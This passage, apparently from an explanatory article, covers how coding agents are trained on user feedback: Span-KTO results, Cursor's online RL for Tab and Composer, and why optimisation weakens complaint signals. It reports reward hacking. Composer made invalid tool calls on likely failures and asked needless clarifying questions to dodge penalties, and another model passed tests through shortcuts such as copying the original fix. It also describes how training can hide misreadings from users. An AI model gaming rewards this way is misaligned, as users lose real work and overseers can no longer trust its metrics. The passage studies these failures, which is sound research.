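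A response that drew a complaint can still be useful for training, because a coding agent's response may contain dozens of sensible actions and one mistake. Discarding all of it wastes good examples. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the model solved 41.8% of tasks when it imitated all responses equally and 37.2% when the team left out those that drew complaints. It solved 44.4% when those responses had a weight of 0.8, but 35.1% when they had a weight of 0.5. This irregular pattern suggests that chance played some part.

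It is less clear that the model got better at understanding what people want. An AI judge scored the models' behaviour on tasks they had failed to solve. Span-KTO improved the scores for efficiency by 34.5%, for communication by 26.5% and for execution errors by 13.9%, but the score for misunderstandings improved much less. This may be partly because SWE-bench tasks come with a written description and no user whose wishes the model has to work out.

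### Composer and the reactions of live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its models on users' reactions while they are using the product. It began with Tab, which predicts a developer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained Tab on which suggestions users accepted and rejected.

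*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests to catch any obvious decline and releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which could have made users less irritable. The first two measures probably overlap with the reward, part of which comes from the model's edits. They show that training changed the behaviour it targeted, but they are weaker evidence of better work than a test that doesn't use users' reactions.

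The team also found two ways in which Composer had learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, which agents use to act, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor had originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

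In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This is closer to ordinary good behaviour, since a good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured questions even when the model made very few edits. The number of edits would have fallen steeply, but the team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

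An invented example shows why users' reactions alone might not reveal this problem. An agent receives 60 easy tasks, of which it can do 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which it can do 30%. If it attempts them all, it completes 66 and users complain about the other 34. If it responds to every hard task with a needless question and the users give up, it completes 54 and draws 6 complaints. The share of its edits that users keep rises from 66% to 90% and complaints fall, although the agent completes less work.

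### Why optimisation weakens the signal

The earlier Bayes' rule example, with 50 misread goals and 144 re-prompts in 1,000 turns, helps explain how training can affect a signal. The table compares three changes that would reduce re-prompts.

| Change | Misread goals | Re-prompts | Misread goals that draw a re-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 144 | 60% |
| The agent misreads half as many goals | 25 | 132 | 60% |
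| Users notice fewer of the misreadings | 50 | 124 | 20% |
| Users re-prompt less after understood requests (8% instead of 12%) | 50 | 106 | 60% |

Training that penalised only re-prompts would favour the last change most, followed by the one that hides misreadings and then the one that halves them. The last change may be harmless or even welcome, for example if the agent works faster or explains itself better. But if misreadings become harder to notice, re-prompts become weaker evidence of them. The share of re-prompts that follow a misreading falls from 21% to 8%, and four in five misreadings then draw no re-prompt.

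Training reinforces whatever lowers the number of complaints, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. Before training starts, nobody has observed how users react to the behaviour it will produce, so a correlation measured in old logs may not hold for the trained agent.

*The Verification Horizon* measured a similar effect with software tests as the reward. Late in training, a model could keep passing the tests while solving fewer problems legitimately, because it had learned shortcuts such as finding the original fix online. An average of 28.6% of attempts across three benchmarks passed the tests while using a shortcut that the team's monitor recognised. When the monitor also penalised these shortcuts during training, the figure fell to 0.6%, and passes without a recognised shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team added new shortcuts to the monitor's list as they appeared, but the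 same monitor imposed the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so these figures leave out any shortcut it did not recognise.

The Qwen team avoids a reward model for user reactions because it expects a stronger agent to exploit the difference between predicted reactions and what users want. Training on a fixed set of real reactions limits this risk, since the agent can't try out new behaviour on a flawed reward model. It doesn't correct reactions that were misleading from the start, so the team labels reactions cautiously and defaults to neutral. Peng and colleagues also default to neutral and check complaints about refusals, but they found that their reward model helped far more when it scored fresh answers. Scoring fresh answers also gives the model being trained the best opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

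Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people with work to do reject bad results that a benchmark might pass. The researchers treat each attempt to exploit the reward as a bug report. This works for failures that users notice and react to, but not for misreadings that nobody notices. Users who discover a misreading a week later may be reacting to a version that Cursor has long since replaced.

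A company can protect itself by tracking measures that it doesn't use as rewards, such as how much work the agent completes and whether people come back. Measuring whether people come back takes time. Song and colleagues needed almost two weeks and 2.2 million users to detect that people were returning less often, and in that time Cursor could release more than 60 versions of Composer. Unless Cursor kept some users on one version throughout, it would struggle to tell which change had made people return less often.
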